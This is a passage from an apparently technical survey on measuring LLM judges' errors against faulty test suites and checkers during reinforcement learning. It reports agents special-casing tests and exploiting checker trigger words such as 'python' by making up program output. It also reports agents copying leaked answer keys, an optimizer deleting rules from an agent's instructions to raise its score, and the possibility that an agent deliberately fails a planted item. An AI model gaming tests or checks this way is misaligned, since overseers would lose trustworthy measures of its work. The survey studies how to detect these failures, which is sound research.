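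The three surviving heuristic solutions passed because LiveCodeBench's own tests covered the problem poorly. Tests drawn at random from the same suite tend to miss the same inputs. *SpecBench* is better here because its held-out tests check something the visible ones do not. But Zhao and colleagues caution that their held-out suite is also finite, so a small gap does not prove that a program is correct.

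Another remedy is to put combined-feature tests in the visible suite, so that agents can work towards them. In *SpecBench*, this narrowed the gap from 35 points to 9 for one database but widened it by 25 points for the compiler. It made little difference on several other tasks.

Held-out tests are less useful for identifying special-casing itself. Across the three agents in *EvilGenie*, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Of these, seven were special-cased, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual input. Each agent also had one special-cased submission that passed the held-out tests, all three on problems with faulty tests.

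The check for edited files had a different weakness in that it could flag harmless changes. Google's Gemini CLI sometimes deleted the test script after passing, probably out of a trained habit of tidying up, and its programs were correct in every such case.

The judge, GPT-5, did better at recognising exploits. It received the problem and the final code, but neither the tests nor their results. It judged 308 submissions by Codex and Claude Code. On the problems with sound tests, it missed no exploits and raised one false alarm. On the nine faulty problems, it missed two exploits and raised two false alarms. These results are encouraging, but the data contained only 12 exploits. Reviewers also checked few of the submissions that no method had flagged, so they may have overlooked other exploits.

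### How the audit misgrades a judge that notices

Judges miss more exploits in larger programs. Zhong and colleagues had two models read transcripts of agents that had passed impossible tasks by exploiting the tests. On LiveCodeBench, the judges caught 86% to 89% of these exploits. On SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

All of those agents had departed from their instructions, so a judge enforcing the instructions should reject them all. An audit that used the altered tests as its standard would count each rejection as a mistake. The table applies this to the SWE-bench transcripts and adds two hypothetical judges for comparison.

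| Judge | Exploits it accepted | Apparent false-reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35–43% | 57–65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50–58% | 42–50% |
| Repeats the test result | 100% | 0% |

The audit ranks the judges in reverse order. The effect is smaller in an ordinary audit, because most passing programs are not special-cased to the tests. If 10% of the passing programs are special-cased, catching 60% of them raises a judge's apparent false-reject rate by six percentage points. Catching 45% raises it by four and a half, so the better judge looks slightly worse.

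An agent's explanation of its code can lead a judge to make the same error as the tests. One task was to make Django's database code stop using two outdated option names. The altered test required an outdated name to take priority over its replacement. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and described it as backward compatibility, meaning older programs would keep working. Claude Opus 4, as the judge, accepted the explanation. The patch also passed the tests, so an audit based on them would count the judge's mistake as a correct verdict.

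A judge told that the tests passed has one more reason to accept a patch fitted to the tests and so repeat their error. However, the experiment by Zhan and colleagues mentioned earlier found no significant effect from such a statement alone.

Withholding the tests can also lead a judge to misread why code is wrong. GPT-5's two misses in *EvilGenie* both involved a problem with an incorrect test. Because GPT-5 couldn't see that test, it may have mistaken code written to pass it for an ordinary error. This matters only if the judge has to identify special-casing, since a judge asked whether the code is correct can reject it without knowing how the error arose.

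Some code that looks special-cased is correct. In one *EvilGenie* problem, the number of decimal places the tests required varied arbitrarily from case to case. Claude Code's program calculated the right value and then formatted it to match the known test cases. GPT-5 flagged this as an exploit, but the human reviewers disagreed because the program had solved the problem. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a judge is right when it rejects a passing program for special-casing.

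Settling these cases takes careful reading. When peralice first skimmed the Fable 5.2 attempts that the graders had marked as cheating, the model's explanations made the flags look like grader errors. On a closer reading, peralice found that the graders were right, because the numbers in the explanations differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solutions did.

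## How checker errors change while a model is trained

When a coding agent learns to special-case its tests, the checker's false-accept rate rises even though the tests haven't changed. This rate is the share of the agent's wrong outputs that the checker accepts, and training changes which wrong outputs the agent writes. An auditor who tracks a judge through a training run may therefore be comparing it with a checker whose error rates are changing. A rising share of correct outputs also causes apparent drift, even when both graders' error rates stay constant.

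### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, sort a checker's errors by what they depend on.

- A random error depends only on whether the output is correct. A checker that reverses one verdict in ten by chance has error rates of 10% throughout training.
- A systematic error also depends on some other property of the task or the output, such as its format. Its rate changes when the policy writes such outputs more or less often.
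- An exploitable error, as Gupta and Joshi use the term, is a systematic false accept that the policy can trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

Most of the checker errors in the earlier cases are systematic. A mathematics checker that cannot parse an answer written in words will reject that answer every time.

### How much random error training tolerates

Youden's index, which earlier described a judge, can also describe a checker with false-accept rate $a$ and false-reject rate $r$:

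$$J = 1 - a - r$$

A correct output earns a reward with probability $1-r$ and a wrong one with probability $a$. The difference between these probabilities, $J$, measures how much more reward the policy gets on average for a correct output than for a wrong one.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show how this quantity scales the learning signal in GRPO. If errors are random, then

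$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When $J$ is positive, training makes correct outputs more likely. When it is zero, training has no direction, and when it is negative, training favours wrong outputs.

Rad and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters on 10,239 Python problems and reversed some of the unit tests' verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training.

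| $J$ | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The theory also predicts that any positive $J$ leads to the same final accuracy, only more slowly. The runs were too short to test that.

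At equal $J$, false accepts did more damage than false rejects. Under the formula, this may be because $\sigma$ differs between the two runs. At an accuracy of 12.8%, $J/\sigma$ is about 1.6 for the checker whose only errors are false rejects and 0.7 for the one whose only errors are false accepts. These values are rough because accuracy varies between problems, and the second checker has the higher ratio once the policy is right more than half the time.

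Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance in an eight-billion-parameter model trained on MBPP. In their main experiment, they chose groups of attempts at random and reversed all the test results in each. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the model's score on new tasks stayed within one percentage point of the score without added errors. At 30% it was two points lower, and from 40% it fell substantially. The uncertainty is wider than these differences. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

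Reversing every verdict in a group changes the sign of each answer's advantage but not its size. If this happens with probability $q$, each answer's average advantage is $(1-2q)$ times the original, so it still has the correct sign whenever $q$ is below one half.

Random errors can still harm training. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were reversed, even though $J$ was still 0.4. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time the model returned to a task, whereas a real test suite repeats its mistakes. They treated MBPP's three original tests per task as error-free, so even the runs without added errors included the false accepts described earlier.

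A checker that is good enough for training can still be a poor standard for an audit, because training averages over many noisy rewards, while each wrong verdict counts against the judge in an audit. Suppose the checker reverses 20% of verdicts at random and the policy is right 90% of the time. A perfect judge would disagree with the checker on 20% of outputs and would have an apparent false-accept rate of 69%.

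### One word that ruins a model

Egashira and colleagues planted systematic errors in an otherwise exact checker. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they always knew the right answer. They trained two models for 500 steps with each version of the checker and then tested them on 500 new problems.

| Error planted in the checker | Accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy, OLMo3-7B |
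|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

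The two trigger words led to different behaviour. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model opened with it and then mostly reasoned correctly, so its accuracy rose during training but levelled off too low. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote something like a Python program and then made up the program's output. The checker rewarded these answers anyway, and the model lost the ability to do the sums. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

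To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and $A^*$ is the advantage that an exact checker would give. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger tend to be better than average.

They then trained OLMo3-7B with 51 three-word triggers. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while rare ones usually faded. For example, "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage (−0.13 and −0.14), but "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's outputs and "let me verify" in only 5.9%. The reward for truly correct answers fell to 0.02 after training with "reason step by" but reached 0.89 with "let me verify".

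Whether a checker error ruins training can therefore depend on the policy being trained. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the same flawed checker had a false-accept rate of zero on its outputs and training went normally.

A checker that makes fewer errors at the start of training can still produce a worse model. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer false accepts at first than when it accepted them on both sides. But the trained models did worse, probably because the rewards pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

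False-reject rates can fall during training because the policy learns to avoid whatever the checker rejects. In one experiment, the checker rejected every answer in English, so its false-reject rate began near 100%. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, and the rate dropped quickly. OLMo3 filled its answers with repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misclassify them.

### Why both findings can hold

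A policy can learn to exploit a checker's systematic errors, but not its random ones. If a checker accepts half of all wrong answers at random, a wrong answer earns 0.5 on average regardless of its wording, and a correct answer earns 1. If the checker instead accepts every answer containing "python", a wrong answer with that word earns 1, the same as a correct one.

Egashira and colleagues tested intermediate cases by making the "python" trigger work only some of the time. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. The models did not exploit the trigger when it worked half the time.

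$J$ also changes as the policy finds a trigger. Suppose a checker accepts all correct answers and the 10% of wrong answers that contain a certain word. At first $J$ is 0.9, a high score. Once the policy puts the word in every wrong answer, the checker accepts them all and $J$ falls to zero. Rad and colleagues allow for changing error rates in their theory but keep them fixed in their experiments.

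In the runs that rewarded near misses, the checker's false-accept rate reached almost 100% by about step 50. With Qwen3 at its final accuracy of 69.2%, a perfect judge would reject about 31% of the outputs that the checker accepts. Because the checker would reject almost nothing, an auditor using it as the standard could not measure the judge's false-accept rate, and a judge that accepted every output would look nearly perfect.

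Planted errors are easier to exploit than many real ones, but real checkers have failed in similar ways. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark whose checker tests only whether the predicted labels are right. Models learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule behind them, and the checker's rewards diverged from the true quality of the answers from about step 250. In Zhang's runs on MBPP, by contrast, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow.

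It is still uncertain how often checkers with an answer key or test suite drift in this way. Gupta and Joshi call this drift a hypothesis because their main evidence comes from a verifier that had no reference and was not used in training. As the models it graded became stronger, the share of wrong answers the verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17%.

### How often trusted checks must appear

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the flawed checker with an exact one at regular intervals. For the errors that had held accuracy down, using the exact checker every 10 steps was enough to make accuracy rise later rather than stay permanently lower. For the "python" trigger, using it every 10 steps slowed the collapse only slightly, and preventing the collapse required using it every 2 steps.

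In most cases the trigger survived, and the models learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed checker therefore accepted everything, and its false-accept rate still rose to 100%. When every attempt in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so only the exact steps favoured correct answers over wrong ones.

These results suggest that trusted checks should start early and be frequent enough to catch a rapid change. If an error can spread to almost all wrong answers within 50 steps, an auditor who checks every 100 steps may find it only after it has spread.

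These results do not show that a judge needs an audit every 2 or every 10 steps. The exact checker supplied rewards, so each use of it pushed the policy back towards correct answers. An audit only measures, so it prevents nothing unless someone acts on the result. But an auditor who can pause training and return to an earlier version of the model may need far fewer checks. The right interval also depends on how fast the policy learns and how easily it finds a trigger.

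The checker's reliability also depends on whether its grades are used as rewards. If it grades audit items only in secret, training does not directly push the policy towards the checker's weaknesses. The policy is more likely to exploit the judge, and the audit can reveal this if the checker does not share the exploited weakness. If the checker's grades on audit items are also used as rewards, the policy can learn to exploit both graders.

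### A gap that opens during training

*SeekJudge* (2026) reports an audit of this kind for agents that operate computer software. During 75 training steps, a judge supplied the reward while a rule-based program graded the same attempts. The judge's pass rate rose more than the program's, by an average across three applications of 4.2 percentage points for the judge SeekJudge, 25.0 for CUAJudge and 2.9 for OS-Themis.

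*SeekJudge* treats the extra rise as a sign that the policy had learned to exploit the judge. However, a faulty program can create a gap even if the judge is perfect and the program's error rates never change. If a share $p$ of outputs is correct, the program accepts

$$p(1-r) + (1-p)a = a + Jp$$

of them. With the illustrative rates used earlier, $a = 0.05$ and $r = 0.10$, $J$ is 0.85. When the policy's true accuracy rises by 20 points, a perfect judge records all 20 and the program only 17, which leaves an extra rise of 3 points.

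Small gaps like those for SeekJudge and OS-Themis could therefore come partly from the program's errors. Errors at these rates could not fully explain the gap for CUAJudge, because even a rise in accuracy from 0% to 100% would produce an extra rise of only 15 points. The 15-point limit no longer applies if the program's error rates also change during training.

Plesner and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used judges' predictions of test results as the reward. With a four-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score on real tests peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's reward kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final score was 0.869, compared with 0.884 when the tests supplied the reward. They trained with each judge only once, and the judge's rewards came from training tasks while the test scores came from new tasks, so the comparison does not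 prove that the policy exploited the smaller judge.

### Eight attempts that count as fewer than two

GRPO collects several attempts at each problem. An auditor can't safely count these as separate observations, because a checker that cannot parse the form of an answer may reject every correct attempt at that problem.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this clustering in 24,998 groups of eight attempts at mathematics problems. The intraclass correlation was 0.53, on a scale where 0 means that errors are no more alike within a problem than between problems, and 1 means that the checker is either right about all eight attempts or wrong about all eight. A standard formula from survey research converts the correlation $\rho$ into an effective number of independent attempts:

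$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho} = \frac{8}{1+7\times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

Suppose an audit covers 125 problems with eight attempts each, and the judge and checker disagree on 10% of the 1,000 outputs. If the outputs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.9 percentage points. If the disagreements cluster as strongly as Xin's errors, the 1,000 outputs give only as much information as about 212 independent ones, and the margin is 4.0 points. A change of three points between two stages of training could then easily be due to chance.

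More attempts at the same problems would hardly help an auditor. As $k$ grows, the effective number of independent attempts per problem approaches $1/\rho$, so even unlimited attempts at one problem count as no more than 1.9 independent attempts. Adding new problems helps much more.

The correlation varied with the form of the answer. It was close to zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. In a smaller, preliminary set of answers from a stronger model, the overall correlation was 0.66, which makes eight attempts equivalent to 1.4 independent ones.

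The figure of 0.53 may overstate how much the form of the answer causes shared errors, because Xin did not separate the effect of form from that of problem difficulty. Xin also calculated the correlation from the checkers' verdicts, without using the human labels collected for another part of the study. But the cause of the clustering does not affect the margin of error.

Clustered errors can be worse for an audit than for training. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of verdicts, the policy's best score was 0.891 if they reversed whole groups of attempts and 0.864 if they reversed single attempts, though they had few runs with single attempts reversed. Reversing whole groups leaves many other groups without errors, so training can still compare the attempts within them. But in an audit, eight attempts that share one error amount to a single observation.

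### When the checker trains the judge

A checker can also change the judge. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, writes on its Kimi site that the model acted as its own critic on tasks that no program can grade, such as writing a research report. In *Kimi K2*, a summary of the company's technical report, Nain adds that the critic ranked pairs of responses using written criteria. During training, the developers kept updating the critic with the model's latest outputs on tasks that a program could grade.

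Other developers train judges on verdicts or labels they treat as correct. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) gives its judge a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. *VeriCUA* (2026), a system for training agents that use graphical interfaces, first trains its judge on examples whose verdicts match the result of an executable check. It then updates the judge on the agent's new attempts.

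Such training should keep a judge close to checkable facts as the policy changes. It could also teach the judge the checker's mistakes. To earn the most reward for agreement, a judge should accept an output with features $x$ whenever

$$P(\text{checker accepts} \mid x) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Random checker errors do not change which verdict gets a judge the most reward, as long as the error rate is below 50%. A checker that reverses 20% of verdicts by chance still accepts 80% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, so the judge does best by giving the correct verdict. Systematic errors can change the best verdict. If the checker rejects nine out of ten correct answers written in words, the judge gets more reward by rejecting all of them.

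An audit against the same checker would count this as an improvement, because the judge agrees with the checker more often as it learns the checker's error. The judge might then make the same error where no checker exists, for instance by marking down a research report that states its results in words. Or it might make the error only on mathematics problems, which would limit the damage.

No published study appears to have measured how many of a checker's errors pass into a judge in this way, or whether they spread to other tasks. The closest evidence comes from *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026), which trained a model to criticise answers to mathematics problems. Adding a reward for critiques that led to correct revised answers improved both the model's critiques and its own solutions. Less accurate rewards can therefore make a critic worse, but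 the errors in that experiment came from how the researchers scored critiques, not from a checker's wrong verdicts on answers.

Researchers could test this directly by borrowing the method of Egashira and colleagues. They would plant a known error in a checker, train a judge on the checker's verdicts, and compare the judge's verdicts with exact labels on tasks that trigger the error and tasks that don't.

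## Auditing a judge with a checker known to err

An auditor can use a faulty checker after finding out how often it is wrong and on which outputs. The auditor first removes the worst items, and can then adjudicate a sample of outputs, correct the judge's measured error rates, and add outputs whose correct verdict is certain in advance.

### Testing the checker before the judge

Each item should pass two tests before a judge grades anything. Its checker should accept several verified solutions written in different ways, and it should reject outputs known to be wrong. Using only the reference solution makes the first test weak, because developers often built the checker around it. The second test needs many wrong outputs, because even if a checker rejects 30 out of 30, its false-accept rate on outputs of that kind could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence.

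In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe how many tasks a thorough review can remove. They started with 6,627 tasks for AI agents from 54 benchmarks and kept the 1,311 that three leading models solved in at most a third of trials. A language model then compared each task's instructions with its tests and kept 307. Human reviewers cut these to 100, and 82 remained after a final round of repairs.

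The reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In four tasks, the grading program waited for simulated events that never happened, so every attempt ran out of time. In another benchmark, agents had to translate programs into Rust, but the tests rejected correct translations whose interface differed from a hand-written one.

Hard tasks are good for finding broken checkers, but they yield few correct outputs on which to measure a judge's false rejects. No system that Shi and colleagues tested passes more than 30% of the final 82 tasks.

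Choosing only items with easily parsed answers, such as whole numbers, avoids many false rejects but leaves out the answers that are hardest to grade. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly warns in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that leaving out difficult cases makes a medical test look better than it will be in actual use.

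The FDA also advises against discarding unclear results. One option is to calculate the error rates twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. An auditor can do the same when a checker crashes or a judge's reply contains no verdict.

Software that hides a judge's failures can make a broken judge look better than a working one. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a language model that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its code-quality scores closer to human ones. The model replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge's replies became unreadable, so the software recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system selected the broken instructions as the best version.

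Removing faulty items may not be enough when the policy is strong. If 90% of outputs are correct, halving the illustrative checker's false-reject rate to 5% still leaves a perfect judge with an apparent false-accept rate of 32.1%.

### Why reviewing only the disagreements misleads

An auditor can adjudicate only the outputs on which the judge and the checker disagree, and assume that both are right about the rest. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis, and used it in the 1990s to evaluate new DNA-based tests for chlamydia against an older, imperfect one. Hadgu (1996) argued in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* that the method overstates a new test's accuracy even when a perfect third test settles the disagreements. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* also found that the bias usually favors the new test.

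Reviewing only the cases where two tests disagree biases the result in the new test's favor, because the review can clear the new test of apparent errors but can't find errors that both tests made. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin flip, instead of with a third test, would increase the apparent agreement.

The FDA's guidance includes a constructed example with 220 patients. Translated into a judge and a checker, it looks like this.

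| Judge | Checker | Outputs | Truly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | 40 | 39 |
| Accepts | Rejects | 5 | 5 |
| Rejects | Accepts | 4 | 1 |
| Rejects | Rejects | 171 | 6 |

An auditor who trusts the checker sees the judge reject 4 of 44 correct outputs, a false-reject rate of 9.1%. An auditor who adjudicates the nine disagreements finds that the judge was right in eight of them. With those labels corrected, the judge appears to reject 1 of 46 correct outputs, or 2.2%. The true rate is 7 of 51, or 13.7%. Six of those seven false rejections are in the last row, which the second auditor never examined, so the adjudication moved the estimate further from the truth.

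Some defended discrepant analysis by arguing that its upward bias roughly cancels the downward bias that errors in the older test usually cause. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite the debate over this claim and conclude that either the raw or the revised estimate may be closer to the truth, depending on the case. Reviewing only the disagreements gives nearly the right answer if shared errors are rare, but the auditor has to examine some agreements to know whether shared errors are rare.

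As of 2007, the FDA knew of no scientifically valid way to estimate a test's accuracy from disagreements alone. Disagreements between a judge and a checker can still show which of the two is right more often.

### Adjudicating some of the agreements too

The remedy is to adjudicate a random sample from each of the four combinations of verdicts and weight the results by the size of each group. Let $N_c$ be the number of outputs in group $c$, and $s_c$ the share of its adjudicated sample that is truly correct. The judge's false-accept rate is then

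$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\sum_{c:\ \text{judge accepts}} N_c\,(1-s_c)}{\sum_{\text{all } c} N_c\,(1-s_c)}$$

The numerator estimates the number of wrong outputs the judge accepted, and the denominator estimates the total number of wrong outputs. The false-reject rate is calculated the same way, with $s_c$ in place of $1-s_c$ and the groups the judge rejected in the numerator. This method does not assume that the judge and the checker err independently.

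Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the method with 3,000 invented cases and a perfect adjudicator who examines 200 from each of four groups. Applied to a judge, the example gives a false-reject rate of 10% according to the checker and 4.4% after adjudication, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Reaching the same precision with outputs drawn at random, regardless of the verdicts, would take about 1,450 adjudications instead of 800.

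A mixed sample also makes blinding more effective. If the sample includes all four groups in random order, an adjudicator cannot infer the verdicts from the sampling method. That inference was possible in the mathematics sample described earlier.

Ruling out rare shared errors requires reading many responses. GPT-5.5 and the symbolic checker jointly rejected 702 responses in that study. Suppose an adjudicator reads 60 of them and finds none correct. At 95% confidence, up to about 32 of the 702 could still be correct, which would give GPT-5.5 a false-reject rate of about 11%. Reading 300 without finding a correct one would lower the upper limit on that rate to about 2%. These figures assume that the responses are independent, so an auditor should spread the sample over as many problems as possible.

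### Correcting the judge's error rates

An auditor who wants to compare many judges on the same outputs may prefer to adjudicate the checker's verdicts once and reuse the results. This takes four quantities:

- $w_1$ and $w_0$ are the shares of outputs that are truly correct among those the checker accepted and those it rejected. The auditor estimates them by adjudicating a random sample of each.
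- $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the shares of the same two groups that the judge accepts. The auditor can count these without adjudication.

If the judge and the checker err independently, given whether the output is correct, the judge accepts every group's correct outputs at the rate $1-\beta$ and its wrong outputs at the rate $\alpha$:

$$m_1 = w_1(1-\beta) + (1-w_1)\,\alpha, \qquad m_0 = w_0(1-\beta) + (1-w_0)\,\alpha$$

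These are the earlier formulas for apparent error rates in a different form. Solving them for the judge's true false-accept rate gives

$$\alpha = \frac{w_1 m_0 - w_0 m_1}{w_1 - w_0}$$

Suppose 94.7% of the outputs that the checker accepted are correct, as are 9.5% of those it rejected. The judge accepts 95% of the first group and 15% of the second, so the audit reports a false-accept rate of 15%. The corrected rate is

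$$\alpha = \frac{0.947 \times 0.15 - 0.095 \times 0.95}{0.947 - 0.095} = \frac{0.0518}{0.852} \approx 6\%$$

The matching formula for false rejects lowers that rate from 5% to almost zero.

The correction is sensitive to errors in $w_0$. If the auditor estimated it from only 100 adjudicated outputs, its 95% interval would run from about 5% to 17%. The judge's corrected false-accept rate would be 10.5% at the lower end and −2.5%, which is impossible, at the upper end. The two shares also depend on how often the policy is right, so the auditor has to estimate them again after further training.

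Correlated errors between the judge and the checker are a more serious problem. Suppose a checker grades 1,000 outputs, half of them correct, and accepts 25 wrong outputs and rejects 50 correct ones. The judge accepts the same 25 wrong outputs and 45 others, and the only correct outputs it rejects are 25 of the 50 that the checker rejected. The judge's true false-accept rate is 70 out of 500, or 14%. The audit gives 13.3%, and applying the correction formula lowers this to 3.6%.

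The figure of 3.6% would not alert the auditor, whereas a judge that copied every verdict would produce an impossible rate of about −11%. The auditor can test for dependence directly with the adjudicated outputs. Among both the truly wrong outputs and the correct ones, the judge should accept about the same share whether the checker accepted or rejected them. If the shares clearly differ, the auditor should use the weighted sample from all four groups instead.

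### Estimating error rates without true labels

Latent-class models estimate both graders' error rates from their verdicts alone. They treat whether each answer is correct as a hidden variable and find the error rates that best explain how often each combination of verdicts occurs.

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 how to estimate the error rates of two diagnostic tests without a perfect reference, using two populations with different rates of the disease. The four combinations of verdicts give three independent figures per population, or six in total. This matches the number of unknowns, which are two error rates for each test and the prevalence in each population. In a judge audit, the two populations could be the outputs of a weak policy and a strong one.

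These savings depend on strong assumptions. The two graders must err independently, which Hawkins and colleagues consider "highly questionable" in most medical cases. Each grader must also have the same error rates in both populations. Training can violate the second assumption, because a stronger policy makes different mistakes from a weaker one.

If a judge copies the checker, the model fits the data perfectly and gives an estimated error rate of zero for both graders. Later models allow for dependence between the graders' errors, but the auditor must choose the form of that dependence. The FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different estimates of accuracy, and it recommends reporting results for a range of models. An auditor with no adjudicated outputs has no good way to choose among these models.

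### Outputs whose correctness is certain

An auditor can construct control outputs that they already know to be correct or incorrect. For code, a known-good control might be a verified program with its variables renamed and its functions rearranged. A known-bad control might be the same program with a bug added, paired with an input that exposes the bug.

The 210 short science answers that Zhu built for the study of reliability statistics are controls of this kind. A missing checklist point usually had a decoy in its place, a sentence of similar length that made a different claim about the same topic. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, credited 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present. These figures show that the judge was lenient, and obtaining them required no checker or adjudicator.

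Controls have to be difficult enough that judges get some of them wrong. On an earlier, easier set of answers, judges from the same model family made too few errors to study. The result can also depend on a few items. In the final set, five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, and the 95% interval for the 10.4% ran from 5.5% to 15.5%.

A fixed set of controls is particularly useful for detecting drift. If the judge grades the same outputs at every stage of training, the policy's progress and the checker's errors cannot affect the comparison. A change in the grades beyond random variation must come from the judge or its instructions.

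A judge's results on the controls can stay stable while its accuracy on the policy's new outputs falls, because those outputs may use an exploit that none of the controls contains. An auditor therefore also needs to adjudicate recent outputs, add controls for any new exploits, and report results on the original set separately.

### Inverted labels and an item no honest answer can pass

Wahi's study covers ten sets of evaluation tasks, nine of them in legal and commercial document review. In each, one language model repeatedly rewrote an agent's or a judge's instructions and kept changes that raised the score. For the compliance tasks, human reviewers had decided whether each contract clause broke the rules.

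A bug inverted some of those decisions. The software that imported them labelled a clause compliant whenever it didn't find a particular piece of text, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. It therefore labelled one contract "compliant" even though required tax clauses were missing. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and marked this as an error.

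The system then removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions because this raised its score. An audit against the same labels would have counted the judge's verdict as correct. A control contract that definitely lacked the tax clauses could have exposed the fault, provided its label did not pass through the same software.

Another faulty item helped reveal cheating. In a set of 47 contract tasks, one reference answer required the agent to report an ordinary full stop in the introduction as a fatal violation. No honest review would do so, yet some runs passed all 47 tasks. The agents had found files from earlier runs that contained the reference answers and copied the expected text. Without access to files, the same agent passed 68.1%. Agents also scored 100% on five other sets by copying answers, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% in clean runs.

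Wahi now plants an impossible item in each task set, and a perfect score triggers an investigation. The item is easy to add and can expose a leaked answer key even if the auditor doesn't know how it leaked. However, an agent could recognise the item and deliberately fail it. Wahi has not observed this, but the study used models from only one family, and most of its task sets had fewer than 20 items.

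An impossible item can also test whether a judge copies its reference. The auditor gives the judge an honest answer and the faulty key. A judge asked to assess true correctness should accept the answer, and a rejection suggests that it would repeat other errors in the key. The auditor must exclude these items from the judge's ordinary error rate because their labels are deliberately wrong.

### How many true labels a judge can save

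Adjudication is the main expense in all of these methods, which is a reason to let a language model do most of it. In Wahi's study of code quality, senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 code directories, and a language model tuned to match their scores labelled the other 39. Wahi argues against putting a language model in this position and acknowledges having done so.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can more than halve the number of true labels needed. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

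A standard statistical result helps explain the limit. When judge verdicts are free and unlimited, an auditor can save a fraction of about $\rho^2$ of the true labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and true correctness. The next table applies this result to a judge that accepts 10% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones.

| Policy's true accuracy | True labels saved |
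|---|---|
| 50% | 64% |
| 80% | 53% |
| 90% | 39% |

The judge grades 90% of outputs correctly in every row. In the last row the policy is also 90% accurate, and the saving is below one half, as the proof requires. The savings shrink because wrong outputs become rarer while the judge makes as many mistakes as before, so a growing share of the outputs it rejects are correct.

The limit should also apply when a second language model reviews a judge's verdicts. If the second model is no more accurate than the judge, the auditor still needs at least half as many true labels as it would without the second model. A more accurate model or a good checker can reduce that number further.

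The savings also depend on the auditor knowing how reliable the judge is. Feng, Shen and colleagues compared their method for certifying models with an ideal version in which the judge's error rates were known exactly. The practical version had to estimate those rates from a small set of human labels, which made it clearly less able to recognise models that deserved to pass.

The number of labels needed also depends on the judge. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. If it accepts 30% of a policy's answers, about 200 true labels are needed to estimate the policy's accuracy to within five percentage points. They recommend first labelling about ten correct and ten wrong answers, then using the judge's error rates on these to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

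When a judge is weak, correcting its results can make them less accurate. Fiedler simulated a comparison of two policies that shared one set of labels. When the judge's Youden's index was 0.3 for one policy and 0.6 for the other, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one.

An auditor who uses adjudicated outputs to improve a judge needs a separate set to measure the improvement. In Wahi's study, a judge tuned on the 15 directories with human scores matched 80% of the labels for those 15 but only 51.9% across all 54.

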